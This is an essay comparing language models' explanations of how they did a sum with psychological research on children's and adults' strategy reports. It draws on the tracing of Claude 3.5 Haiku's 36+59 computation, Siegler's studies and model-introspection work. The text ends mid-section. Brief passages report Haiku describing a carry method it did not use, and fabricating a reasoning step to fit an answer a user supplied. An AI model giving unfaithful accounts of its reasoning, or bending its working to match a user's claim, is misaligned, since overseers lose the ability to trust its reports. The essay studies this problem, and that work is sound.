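# Telling which strategy a language model used from the one it describes

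## What a model says about a sum and what it computes

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and produces text piece by piece. People often ask these models how they reached an answer. The models reply fluently, but their replies may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Simple arithmetic is convenient for studying this problem because a sum has one right answer and several familiar ways to reach it. Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades with people, especially children learning to add.

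The best-known case in a model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1," and then described adding the tens (3+5+1=9) to get 95. This is the carry method taught in schools. But the researchers had also traced the internal activity that led to the 95, and they found a different procedure.

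### Inside the sum

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. Part of each layer moves information between positions in the text, so the computation at an equals sign can use the 36 and the 59 before it. Another part processes the information at each position separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write a longer reply, the model adds the new token to the text and runs again. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 without writing out any working, so the addition had to happen inside the layers.

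Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computes a sum by following its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. They identified these features using a simplified stand-in for the model, and found two pathways running in parallel.

One pathway estimates the size of the sum 36 + 59. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit. It combines the 9 at the end of 59 with the 6 at the end of 36 and looks up the last digit of their sum, which is 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate is off by three, but any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the first pathway can be rough as long as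 the second is exact. We call this the estimate-plus-units method.

The model's description is only partly wrong. Like most adults, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, and both the description and the computation use it to get a final 5 from 6 and 9. But the carry has no counterpart in the traced pathways. The school procedure needs the 1 from 15 before anyone can write the tens digit, whereas the traced computation gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum, which can be made without first working out the ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, mentions two other things the researchers might have found, a huge memorised table of sums or the longhand method itself, but they found neither.

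The researchers based the feature labels on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, recording how active each feature was at the equals sign. They traced the answer 95 in a bare calculator-style prompt and again in the conversation quoted above, and found the same groups of features both times. The second tracing matters because a model might add one way when it completes a formula and another way when it talks to a person.

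They also checked that the last-digit feature affects the model's answer, using a task that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to supply the year, which it computes by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 plus 9. An intervention is a change like this one, to part of a model's internal state or to its text, made to see whether the answer changes.

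Even so, the evidence for the mismatch is one exchange with one model. Anthropic released that model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as its lightweight model in October 2024, and it is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they chose their published cases from those successes. They also traced how the model produced the number 95 but not how it produced the sentence about carrying, so the study gives much stronger evidence about where the answer came from than about where the explanation did.

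At least one other model adds in a similar way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own. Llama places numbers on circles, like hours on a clock face, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 5, the sum 8+6=14 lands on the same spot as 4, 9 and 19; the circle of period 20 separates them. The details differ from Claude's method, but both models combine partial answers into a complete one. This makes it less likely that the estimate-plus-units method is unique to one model, though it doesn't show how often models misdescribe what they do.

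### Strategies, reports and faithfulness

A strategy is a procedure for getting from a problem to an answer. Counting on from one of the numbers, carrying, and recalling a fact are all strategies. Calling a procedure a strategy does not imply that anyone chose it or could describe it. Researchers already use the word this way for models. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) examines whether a model that multiplies two-digit numbers works through the steps internally or recalls the product directly, and treats the step-by-step route as the strategy to test for.

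A strategy report is any statement, by a person or a model, of how an answer came about. It is faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says that a model's explanation of a decision can be plausible and still bear no relation to the computation that led to it. The report on 36+59 is a clear example. It is plausible because its arithmetic is correct and it reaches the right number.

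The answer could not have shown which method the model used either, because the carry method and the estimate-plus-units method, done correctly, both give 95 and agree on every other sum. To tell two strategies apart without examining the model's internals, a researcher needs a diagnostic problem, one on which the strategies would take different amounts of time or produce different errors or answers.

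A report can also match the process by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the accuracy of a self-report from its grounding, meaning whether the report depends on the internal state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to produce that sentence. Similarly, another model might really carry the 1 but describe carrying only because textbooks do. Its report would be faithful on this sum but unreliable on the next, where the model might add differently and still describe carrying. A single match between report and process is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports track its strategies. Reports that change when the strategy changes would be better evidence.

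### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the sum directly, with no written reasoning beforehand, and then gave a self-explanation, which is a strategy report that comes after the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that a self-explanation comes from separate, later computation, which starts from a text that already contains the answer. This later computation may or may not use whatever produced the answer. The layers can move information forward from earlier positions in the text, so traces of the original computation may still be available when the model explains itself. Whether the model uses those traces is an empirical question.

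A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next forward pass, so if it writes down a carried 1, it can use that 1 when it adds the tens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares two prompts on additions of two, four and six digits. One asks for the answer alone, and the other asks for step-by-step reasoning first.

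A model may write out steps before its answer without using them to reach it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* tests for this by letting a model write out the partial products of a long multiplication, changing one of them by up to 9 in either direction, and checking whether the total the model then writes changes by the same amount. If it does, the model was adding the written numbers, and if the total stays the same, it was getting the answer some other way. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) treats explanations as something that can be unfaithful whether they appear in a chain of thought or after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an unfaithful chain of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a cosine it could not compute, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand, and the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would produce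 it.

In psychology, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) makes a similar distinction. A report is concurrent if the person puts information into words while attending to it, as when an experimenter asks them to think aloud, and retrospective if they answer a question about earlier thinking. A model's self-explanation has the timing of a retrospective report, and its chain of thought has the timing of thinking aloud.

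A chain of thought is only partly like thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon were mainly interested in speech that follows from thinking without changing it, whereas a chain of thought affects what comes next, as written steps do when someone works a sum on paper. People's speech can also affect their thinking. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy on simple addition and generally slowed them down. Psychologists call such changes in performance reactivity. In the same study, retrospective reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks.

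Retrospective reports from people and models also differ in how strongly detail supports them. Ericsson and Simon imagine an experimenter asking someone who has just solved a problem whether they used subgoals. A bare "yes, I used them" proves little. If the person at once names particular subgoals that fit the problem and agree with other evidence about the solution, it is hard to explain the answer without supposing that the person remembers them. Claude's reply had that sort of detail, including the 15 and the 3+5+1, but it lacked the agreement with other evidence. Anyone who sees 36+59 and knows the carry method can fill in those numbers without having used it, and a language model can do so easily.

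### Evidence beside the report

Psychologists who study arithmetic have long collected such evidence, and they need it. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes young children who said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Three kinds of evidence recur in this work, and none of them requires a look inside the head:

- **Solution times**, also called latencies, run from seeing a problem to answering it, and a child who uses the min strategy (counting up from the larger number as many times as the smaller number says) should take longer on 6+3 than on 6+2.
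- **Error patterns** record which wrong answers occur, on which problems and how often, and a child who works out 8×4 by repeated addition and loses count by one will answer 28 or 36.
- **Strategy use across trials** shows whether someone keeps to one method, and most of the children in Siegler's addition research reported at least three.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a strategy report. Siegler's work supports trusting a report when solution times, grouped by the strategy each person claims, match what that strategy predicts. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people who explain their own thinking do not observe it, but infer what would plausibly have led to the response. Another view is that the written reasoning in a chain of thought can be part of the computation itself. Dalton supports this with the finding that reasoning written by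 the fully trained version of a model also helped less-trained versions reach the right sum. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that no number of transcripts can show whether an explanation drew on the cause of an answer, so researchers have to examine the computation itself.

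## The view that strategy reports can be trusted when solution times back them

Psychologists who defend strategy reports hold that a report becomes credible when it predicts something the person did not say, such as how long the answer took. Their best case comes from young children's addition. Researchers first tried to infer children's strategies from solution times alone, and they reached a simple conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

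### The min model

Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, explained why he would not rely on first graders to say how they added. An experimenter might unwittingly reward some kinds of answer, talking might change the method, and young children might say nothing useful or something misleading. Errors would not help much either, because he wanted to identify procedures that give correct answers. He reasoned that since different computer programs for the same problem usually take different times to run, a child's solution times should show which procedure the child is using.

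Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, described the candidate programs in terms of a counter that can do two things: jump to a number and go up by one. If the jump takes a seconds and each step up takes b seconds, a sum that needs x steps takes a + bx seconds. There are five ways to add two numbers with such a counter, and they need different numbers of steps:

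| Procedure | Steps for 3+6 | Steps for 6+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, count up both numbers | 9 | 9 |
| Start at the first number, count up the second | 6 | 3 |
| Start at the second number, count up the first | 3 | 6 |
| Start at the smaller number, count up the larger | 6 | 6 |
| Start at the larger number, count up the smaller | 3 | 3 |

The last row is the min strategy. According to the min model, children always add this way, so solution time rises linearly with the smaller of the two numbers being added.

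Supes and Groen timed 30 first graders on all 21 addition problems with sums up to 5, and the min model fitted best, with a slope of 0.71 seconds per count. Groen then timed 37 first graders, who answered 55 problems with sums up to 9 on each of five days by pressing numbered buttons. He fitted all five models to each child separately. The min model fitted best for 20 children, the model of counting from zero fitted best for one, and no model fitted the other 16 acceptably. Pooling the 20 children's times gave a slope of 0.34 seconds per count, and the fitted line accounted for 57% of the variation in average time between problems.

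Groen also noticed that children answered doubles such as 3+3 and 4+4 faster than the model predicted. When he treated the doubles as memorised rather than counted, the slope rose to 0.41 seconds and the share of variance explained rose to 76%. His guess was reasonable, but he had picked out the doubles because their times were too short, so the better fit was not independent evidence that children had memorised them.

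Groen and Parkman's 1972 paper made the min model standard. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) summarise its results in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. Each count took first graders about 410 milliseconds, with doubles again an exception. In adults the slope was only 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. They suggested that adults recall most answers and count only when recall fails, on about 5% of trials. This would explain the slope, since 5% of 410 is about 20. On this account, the 20 milliseconds is an average over many trials with no counting and a few with slow counting, rather than the time adults take for each count.

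The same thing could have been happening in the children's data. Suppes and Groen had already warned that a good fit did not show that children add as the model describes, and that different children might use different methods. They also pointed out that, under suitable assumptions about search time, a child who looked up answers in a memorised table could produce exactly the times the min model predicts. Even so, psychologists widely accepted the min model for the next 15 years.

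### What the averages hid

Siegler's 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, tested the model differently. Siegler gave simple additions to kindergarteners, first graders and second graders, and for each trial he had both a solution time and the child's own account of how they got the answer. He first averaged the times over all trials, as earlier researchers had done, and like them found that the times rose linearly with the smaller addend. From that result alone, he would have concluded that the children consistently used the min strategy.

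The children's reports did not fit that conclusion. They described five approaches, including counting from one and recalling the answer, and reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Siegler then grouped the trials by the approach the child reported. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in earlier studies or in his own data as a whole. It explained less than 40% for each of the other approaches.

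A made-up example shows how a mixture of strategies can look like a single strategy. Suppose children use the min strategy on 36% of trials and take 2 + m seconds, where m is the smaller addend. On the other 64%, they take 3 seconds regardless of the problem. The average time is then 0.36 × (2 + m) + 0.64 × 3, or 2.64 + 0.36m seconds.

| Smaller addend (m) | Min trials, 36% (seconds) | Other trials, 64% (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
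|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.08 |

On most trials the children do not count up from the larger number, and when they do, each count takes a full second. But the averages form a perfect straight line, so a researcher who had only the last column would think that every child counts up, at 0.36 seconds a count. Real data are messier, because children choose the min strategy more often on some problems than on others, and other methods, such as counting from one, also take longer on larger sums. Averaging them still leads to the same mistake, and collecting more data would not correct it, because that would only make the averages more precise.

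Sorting trials by the reported strategy can correct it if the reports are at least somewhat accurate. If the children in the example always report correctly whether they used the min strategy, the trials they call min trials will have a slope of 1 second per count, and the rest will have a slope of zero. If their reports are unrelated to what they did, both groups will contain the same mixture and both slopes will be 0.36. If the reports are right four times out of five, whichever method the child used, the slopes will be about 0.69 and 0.12. The gap between the slopes therefore gives some indication of how accurate the reports are.

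On this view, a report can be trusted when sorting trials by the reported strategy makes independent data more orderly. Groen's treatment of the doubles lacked that independence, because he used the solution times to decide which problems to treat as memorised. Siegler sorted the trials by what the children said, and then looked at the times.

However, a child might say she had counted because she noticed that the answer took a while. Her reports could then separate slow answers from fast ones quite well even if she didn't remember counting. Passing the test therefore shows that reports carry information about strategies, but not how people get that information. Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people infer their mental processes is partly about how they get it.

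### Other evidence that reports track strategies

Counting is sometimes visible or audible, so researchers can check children's reports against it as well. In a study with Eric Jenkins, Siegler gave 4- and 5-year-olds seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. He videotaped them as they worked and asked after every problem how they had solved it. None of the nine children had shown knowledge of the min strategy beforehand, and seven discovered it during the study. The tapes revealed which children gave reports that contradicted their audible counting. A tape helps much less when a child counts silently, and the researcher then has to rely more on the report and the solution time.

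The strategies identified in this way also changed as expected when the problems changed. When the experimenters introduced problems such as 24+3, which takes 27 counts starting from one but only three starting from the larger number, the min strategy rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. If the classifications had been mostly noise, they would hardly have shifted so sharply with the amount of work each strategy required.

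Sorting trials by strategy also changes what researchers conclude about adults. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, gave 40 simple additions to 60 young and 60 elderly adults and classified the strategy on every trial. On the trials classified as recall, they found no reliable difference in how fast the two groups retrieved the facts. The elderly adults took longer overall, which might suggest slower memory for addition facts, but they may instead have been slower to take in the digits and say the answer. Geary and Wiley argue that if groups use different mixes of strategies, averaging over those strategies would almost certainly bias an estimate of how fast people process information.

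Barrouillet and Thevenot describe a similar result from LeFevre and colleagues in 1996. Adults said they recalled the answer to more than 80% of small additions but only 47% of large ones, excluding doubles. Adults usually take longer on larger sums, and much of that difference disappeared when LeFevre and colleagues looked only at trials on which people reported recall. Some of it remained, and the study had only 16 adults, who solved each problem once. Barrouillet and Thevenot suspect that adults count very rapidly even on sums as small as 3+2, and the reports cannot settle that dispute about solution times.

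Solution times also supported people's strategy reports in experiments where they practised a repeating set of two-digit arithmetic problems. Before each answer, they pressed a button to indicate whether they would calculate it or recall it. People speed up quickly when they start practising a task and more slowly later on, and psychologists often describe this with one smooth curve. But among those who used both methods often, separate curves for calculated and recalled answers fitted each person's times better than a single curve did. Pooling everyone's data hid this advantage, because the single curve then fitted almost perfectly. This evidence is weaker than Siegler's because the experimenters allowed about one second for a recalled answer and 18 seconds for a calculated one, so the button press helped determine the times it was supposed to explain.

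### Which thoughts a person can report

The sorting test can show that reports are accurate, and Ericsson and Simon's theory offers an explanation of why. In their theory, short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. People can put these items into words while working on a task. Immediately afterwards, some are still in short-term memory and help the person retrieve others from long-term memory. People cannot report information that never reached short-term memory, so if asked about it, they can only infer an answer.

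An adult adding 3 and 4 may have the two numbers, the plus sign and the 7 in short-term memory. The 7 comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report. To multiply 17 by 45, the person has to hold several intermediate results, such as the 3 carried while multiplying 45 by 7 and the partial product 315, and could report any of them. Practice can make a procedure automatic. It then typically runs about ten times faster, according to Ericsson and Simon, and its intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory, so the person can no longer report them.

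Ericsson and Simon also distinguish three levels of report. At Level 1, people voice something already in words. At Level 2, they first have to translate it into words, for example from a mental picture. At Level 3, they also have to do something further, such as pick out one kind of thought or give reasons. They may then have to produce information they would not otherwise have attended to, which can change how they do the task. Thinking aloud at the first two levels should not change their method, though it may slow them down a little.

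A child who silently says "6, 7, 8, 9" to solve 3+6 is therefore in a good position to report it. The numbers are already words, counting takes a few seconds, and the experimenter asks as soon as it is over. A question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", is much less likely to reveal what happened on any one trial, because memories of similar problems interfere with one another and people may fall back on general knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks. Siegler's method of asking about each trial avoids much of this, but it is still better at detecting counting than at distinguishing recall from a count so practised that it has become automatic. By Ericsson and Simon's account, people would have no steps to report in either case and might say "I just knew it."

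The theory is a useful guide, but it doesn't remove the need to check. Russo and colleagues looked both for reactivity and for reports that were not veridical, meaning that they left out thoughts the person had or included thoughts the person did not have. They had 24 students do four tasks under different reporting conditions and compared the results with what Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted:

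- **Choosing between two gambles** should have been safe, but thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.
- **Finding the missing piece of a visual pattern** looked risky, because people had to turn pictures into words, but thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy or speed.
- **Adding three three-digit numbers** also looked risky, because of the load on short-term memory, and here accuracy did fall, by 14 points.

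The reports people gave after the addition task were even more worrying. Russo and colleagues counted the early intermediate steps in each report. People who thought aloud mentioned 3.6 on average. Those who reported afterwards with only their answer in front of them mentioned 0.6, which suggests they had forgotten a lot. Those who reported afterwards with the problem in front of them mentioned 5.2. Some of the extra steps may be real ones that people thinking aloud left out, since there is no perfect record of what anyone thought. But people who can see the problem can also rework it and report those steps instead, and Russo and colleagues took the pattern as a sign of fabrication.

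These sums took about 15 seconds and put a heavy load on memory, so they are poor evidence about a child's report on 3+6. But they show that a detailed account can come from working through the problem again. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test for reactivity by comparing people who report with people who work in silence.

Siegler's study offers a partial check of this kind. His average solution times followed the same pattern as those in earlier experiments, including Groen's, which had relied on times instead of children's explanations. Asking children for reports therefore did not disturb that pattern, but it could still have changed how often they used each strategy, because quite different mixtures of strategies can produce a rising line of average times.

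### What the same test would ask of a model

Ericsson and Simon's theory does not carry over straightforwardly to language models, because it depends on the small capacity of human short-term memory, what passes through it, and how quickly its contents fade. The sorting test does not depend on any of these. It requires a set of answers, a strategy report for each, and an independent measurement that should differ between the reported strategies. A researcher could apply it to a model without first knowing whether the model remembers anything about how it reached an answer.

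A model explaining its answer is in much the same position as the people who reported their strategies with the problem in front of them, so the detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36+59 is weak evidence that it used the strategy it describes. Such reports would have better support if, over many sums, the answers a model attributes to carrying differed measurably from those it attributes to another strategy, in the way the two strategies predict.

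The sorting test requires the model's reports to vary. If the model says it used carrying on every sum, there is no second group to compare with the first. Its reports might be correct or might be a stock phrase, and the test could not show which. A single exchange, like the one about 36+59, has the same problem because it contains only one report.

The reports also need to reflect more than the difficulty of the problem. A model might report recalling the answer to 3+4 and carrying a digit in 36+59 simply because people usually describe small and large sums that way. Sorting by report would then separate easy problems from hard ones, which would make almost any measurement look more orderly. A fairer comparison would use the same sum, or closely matched sums, for which the model sometimes reports one strategy and sometimes another. If the measurements still differed as expected for those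 strategies, the size of the sums could not explain the difference.

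## The view that strategy reports are reconstructed after the fact

A child who decides she must have counted because her answer took a while is inferring her strategy from a clue, as an observer might. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people routinely explain their own thinking this way, and that it feels to them like remembering. On this view, strategy reports are guesses about what probably happened, and they are often right, but only because people often guess well.

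### Guessing at one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which the researchers knew what had influenced people because they had arranged it. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

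In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to hang a weight on one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they usually found the solution within a minute. Some of them had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew to be a useless hint. These people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

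Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behavior using shared theories about what causes what. People generally believe that shoppers care about the knit of a stocking, so a shopper who has to give a reason mentions the knit. Outsiders who only heard an experiment described tended to give the same reasons as the participants, which suggests that both groups drew on the same theories. A report based on such a theory is accurate whenever the real cause is also the plausible one, so a child who correctly reports counting may still be guessing. To find out whether reports draw on anything more, researchers need cases where the real strategy differs from the one most people would name.

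Hurlburt (1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson on one side and Ericsson and Simon on the other as typical of a polarised field in *The debate over the validity of verbal reports*. He quotes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that their evidence was "consistent with the most pessimistic view" of people's ability to report on their thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied that many of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments asked about things people had never attended to, so they had no memory of them to report. Asking people why they did something also invites them to theorise. A shopper might have accurately reported her thoughts while looking at the stockings and still not have known that the stockings' position affected her choice.

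The two sides disagree less about arithmetic than this suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what intermediate results they reach, and deny only that people observe the processes behind them. In arithmetic, intermediate results such as the numbers in a count often reveal the strategy, so the disagreement matters most for strategies that leave little to remember.

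### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

To solve 17+8−8, a child can add 8 and then subtract it, or notice that the two 8s cancel and answer 17. The second method is much faster, so solution times can reveal it even when the child describes the other method. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment with problems of this form, A+B−B, that Siegler and Stern published in 1998.

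They tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. These children solved problems once a week for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, one group received only A+B−B problems, while the other group received an equal mix of these and problems such as 17+8−5, where the shortcut does not work. The researchers videotaped the children, timed them, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. They then classified each trial:

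| Classification | What the child reported | Time and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Adding and subtracting all the numbers | 8 seconds or more, with behaviour that fitted the report |
| Negation | Adding the first two numbers, then answering without subtracting | Behaviour that fitted the report |
| Shortcut | No adding or subtracting | Within 4 seconds, with no visible computation |
| Unconscious shortcut | Computing the answer | Within 4 seconds, with no visible computation |
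| Computation/shortcut | Using the shortcut | More than 4 seconds |

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. Their times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unconscious use to under 3 seconds on the trial where it occurred. In the group that received blocks of A+B−B problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole.

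The children said they had computed these answers, but judging by their times, they almost certainly had not. Children who had been taking 12 seconds to add and subtract are unlikely to have suddenly done both in under 3. They were able to describe the shortcut, since *Unconscious Insights*, a short article on the experiment, reports that 80% of them did so within five trials of first using it. Before then, some may have thought that skipping the working was not allowed, or repeated what they had said about the previous problem. Such habits could also wear off within a few trials, so calling the shortcut "unconscious" goes a little beyond the evidence.

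This result limits how far solution times can justify trusting reports. In Siegler's earlier addition study, times and reports agreed well when he grouped the trials by reported strategy. Here they disagreed, mainly during the short period when children were changing strategies. A comparison of average times could easily miss this, because a few very quick answers would barely change the average of the many trials on which children really had computed.

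### How a strategy might become reportable

Siegler and Araya built a computer simulation, SCADS*, to explain the delay. It starts with procedures for adding and subtracting, and with the rule that any number minus itself is zero. With practice, computation takes up less of its limited processing capacity, leaving more for interrupting a calculation and trying something else. At first it interrupts after adding A and B, but later it compares the last two numbers before computing anything.

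SCADS* can report a strategy only when the number of times it has used the strategy, multiplied by the strategy's average duration, passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10, SCADS* can report computation, which takes 12 seconds, after one use. The shortcut takes 3 seconds, so SCADS* cannot report it until the fourth use.

Siegler and Araya ran the simulation 50 times, varying the settings to represent different children. It found the shortcut every time, and it used the unconscious version in 81% of runs. On the three problems before the first report of the shortcut, it used the unconscious version 60% of the time, compared with 7% overall. This resembles the children's pattern, but it is weak evidence for the threshold rule, because Siegler and Araya designed SCADS* to reproduce the findings of the 1998 experiment. The simulation shows that a rule of this kind could produce the delay,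 but not that children's minds use one.

Taken alone, the rule also predicts that a strategy a child can report should stay reportable, because the number of uses multiplied by the average duration is the total time spent on the strategy, which can only grow. Siegler and Araya's comparison with the children does not test this prediction. Ericsson and Simon, however, expect people to stop reporting the steps of a procedure once it is well practised. Both could be true at different stages, if a strategy becomes reportable after some use and stops being reportable after much more practice. A few weeks of observation would capture only the first change.

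Siegler's study with Jenkins of children discovering the min strategy is evidence of a similar delay that does not depend on a time limit. Siegler reports that some children realised they had found a new and more efficient way to add, while others did not notice that they were doing anything different. Some of those who did not notice said they had counted from one, though their audible counting showed otherwise. Siegler also cites this study as evidence that reports from children as young as five are generally valid. Both conclusions can hold if most reports are right and the mistakes occur mainly when a strategy is new.

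In both experiments, the children who misreported their method named one they already knew. Nisbett and Wilson could say that the children gave the usual account of how people do such sums. Ericsson and Simon could reply that a quick new method leaves little in short-term memory, so a child who has to answer falls back on memories of earlier problems. Under either explanation, the errors favour familiar strategies, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it described carrying the 1.

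### Instructions that change the report

If people fill gaps in their memory with whatever seems plausible, an experimenter can influence their reports by changing what seems plausible. *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) tested this with adults doing simple arithmetic. One group's instructions favoured recalling the answer, another's favoured working it out, and a silent group gave no reports. The instructions changed both the strategies people reported and their solution times.

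Solution times changed along with the reports, which makes the result harder to interpret. If only the reports had changed, the instructions would clearly have made some of them inaccurate. But some people may have switched strategies to suit the instructions and then reported the new ones faithfully. Those reports would still not describe how these people normally add. A researcher who wanted to know how often adults recall sums would get the wrong answer in either case.

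In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) asked 64 adults to solve single-digit multiplication problems, sometimes stressing speed and sometimes accuracy. Half of the adults also reported how they had solved the problems. The demands of the task most affected adults who were less fluent in arithmetic, who worked more slowly and more accurately when they had to give reports. An average over everyone could therefore hide a substantial effect on the people whose strategies vary most.

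The wording of a question can shape how a language model describes its strategy. "How did you carry the 1?" presupposes that the model carried a 1, and even a neutral question may prompt the kind of explanation that usually follows it in human writing. If several such explanations agree, that is only weak evidence that they are true, because the same wording could have produced them all.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

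Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added because it learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which people wrote about their own methods, while its own method of adding came from training that adjusted its internal connections in whatever way made the right answer more likely. That method need not resemble any described in the training data, and learning to imitate human explanations does not specifically train a model to describe its own method.

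This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior, with textbook methods as the shared theory. It explains why the model's report was fluent and why its error was a familiar one. But the explanation is a hypothesis, because the tracing covered only the model's answer, not its report. If it is right, a model's report should stay the same when the model's internal method changes, and a different model should be able to write an equally accurate report.

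In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that explaining and computing follow different routes inside a model. He wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three ways: as instructions for solving it, as an equation with its answer, and as a sentence about an everyday situation. He recorded how a small model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, represented each text internally. The instructions clustered well away from the equations and the everyday sentences, which lay closer to each other.

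This result supports less than Zhang concludes from it. Instructions contain different words from equations, so a model could represent them differently even if it used the same machinery to explain and to compute. He also compared texts he had supplied, rather than a model's answer and its explanation of that answer. To show that the machinery is separate, he would need to disrupt the computation behind an answer and find that the explanation stayed the same.

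On 36+59, Haiku added correctly but described its method wrongly. His other examples show the opposite failure. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly explained how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Both failures suggest that what a model does can differ from what it explains, but only Haiku gave a false report of its strategy.

### Whether a model can consult its own states

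Researchers who study introspection in models reply that a model's strategies and its reports about them may be connected even if it learned them separately. While learning to predict text, or in later training, a model might acquire some ability to use its internal states when it describes itself. These researchers look for privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it.

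A model can report correctly on itself without privileged access to its own workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. Later work found that its answers followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. The model was inferring the temperature from what it had written, as a child might infer that she counted because the answer took a while. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict the temperature of other models.

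A common test is therefore to compare a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did. But it could have done this by working out internally what it would answer, which requires no knowledge of how it reaches its answers.

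### Reporting instilled preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe what drives their decisions. They further trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person weighed five features of the options, such as ceiling height, using weights the researchers had set at random between −100 and +100. The researchers never showed the models these weights.

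The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models actually used. They asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature in separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their choices. Nor could the models use common sense to work out, for example, whether the Macbeth in this study liked high ceilings.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for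 GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

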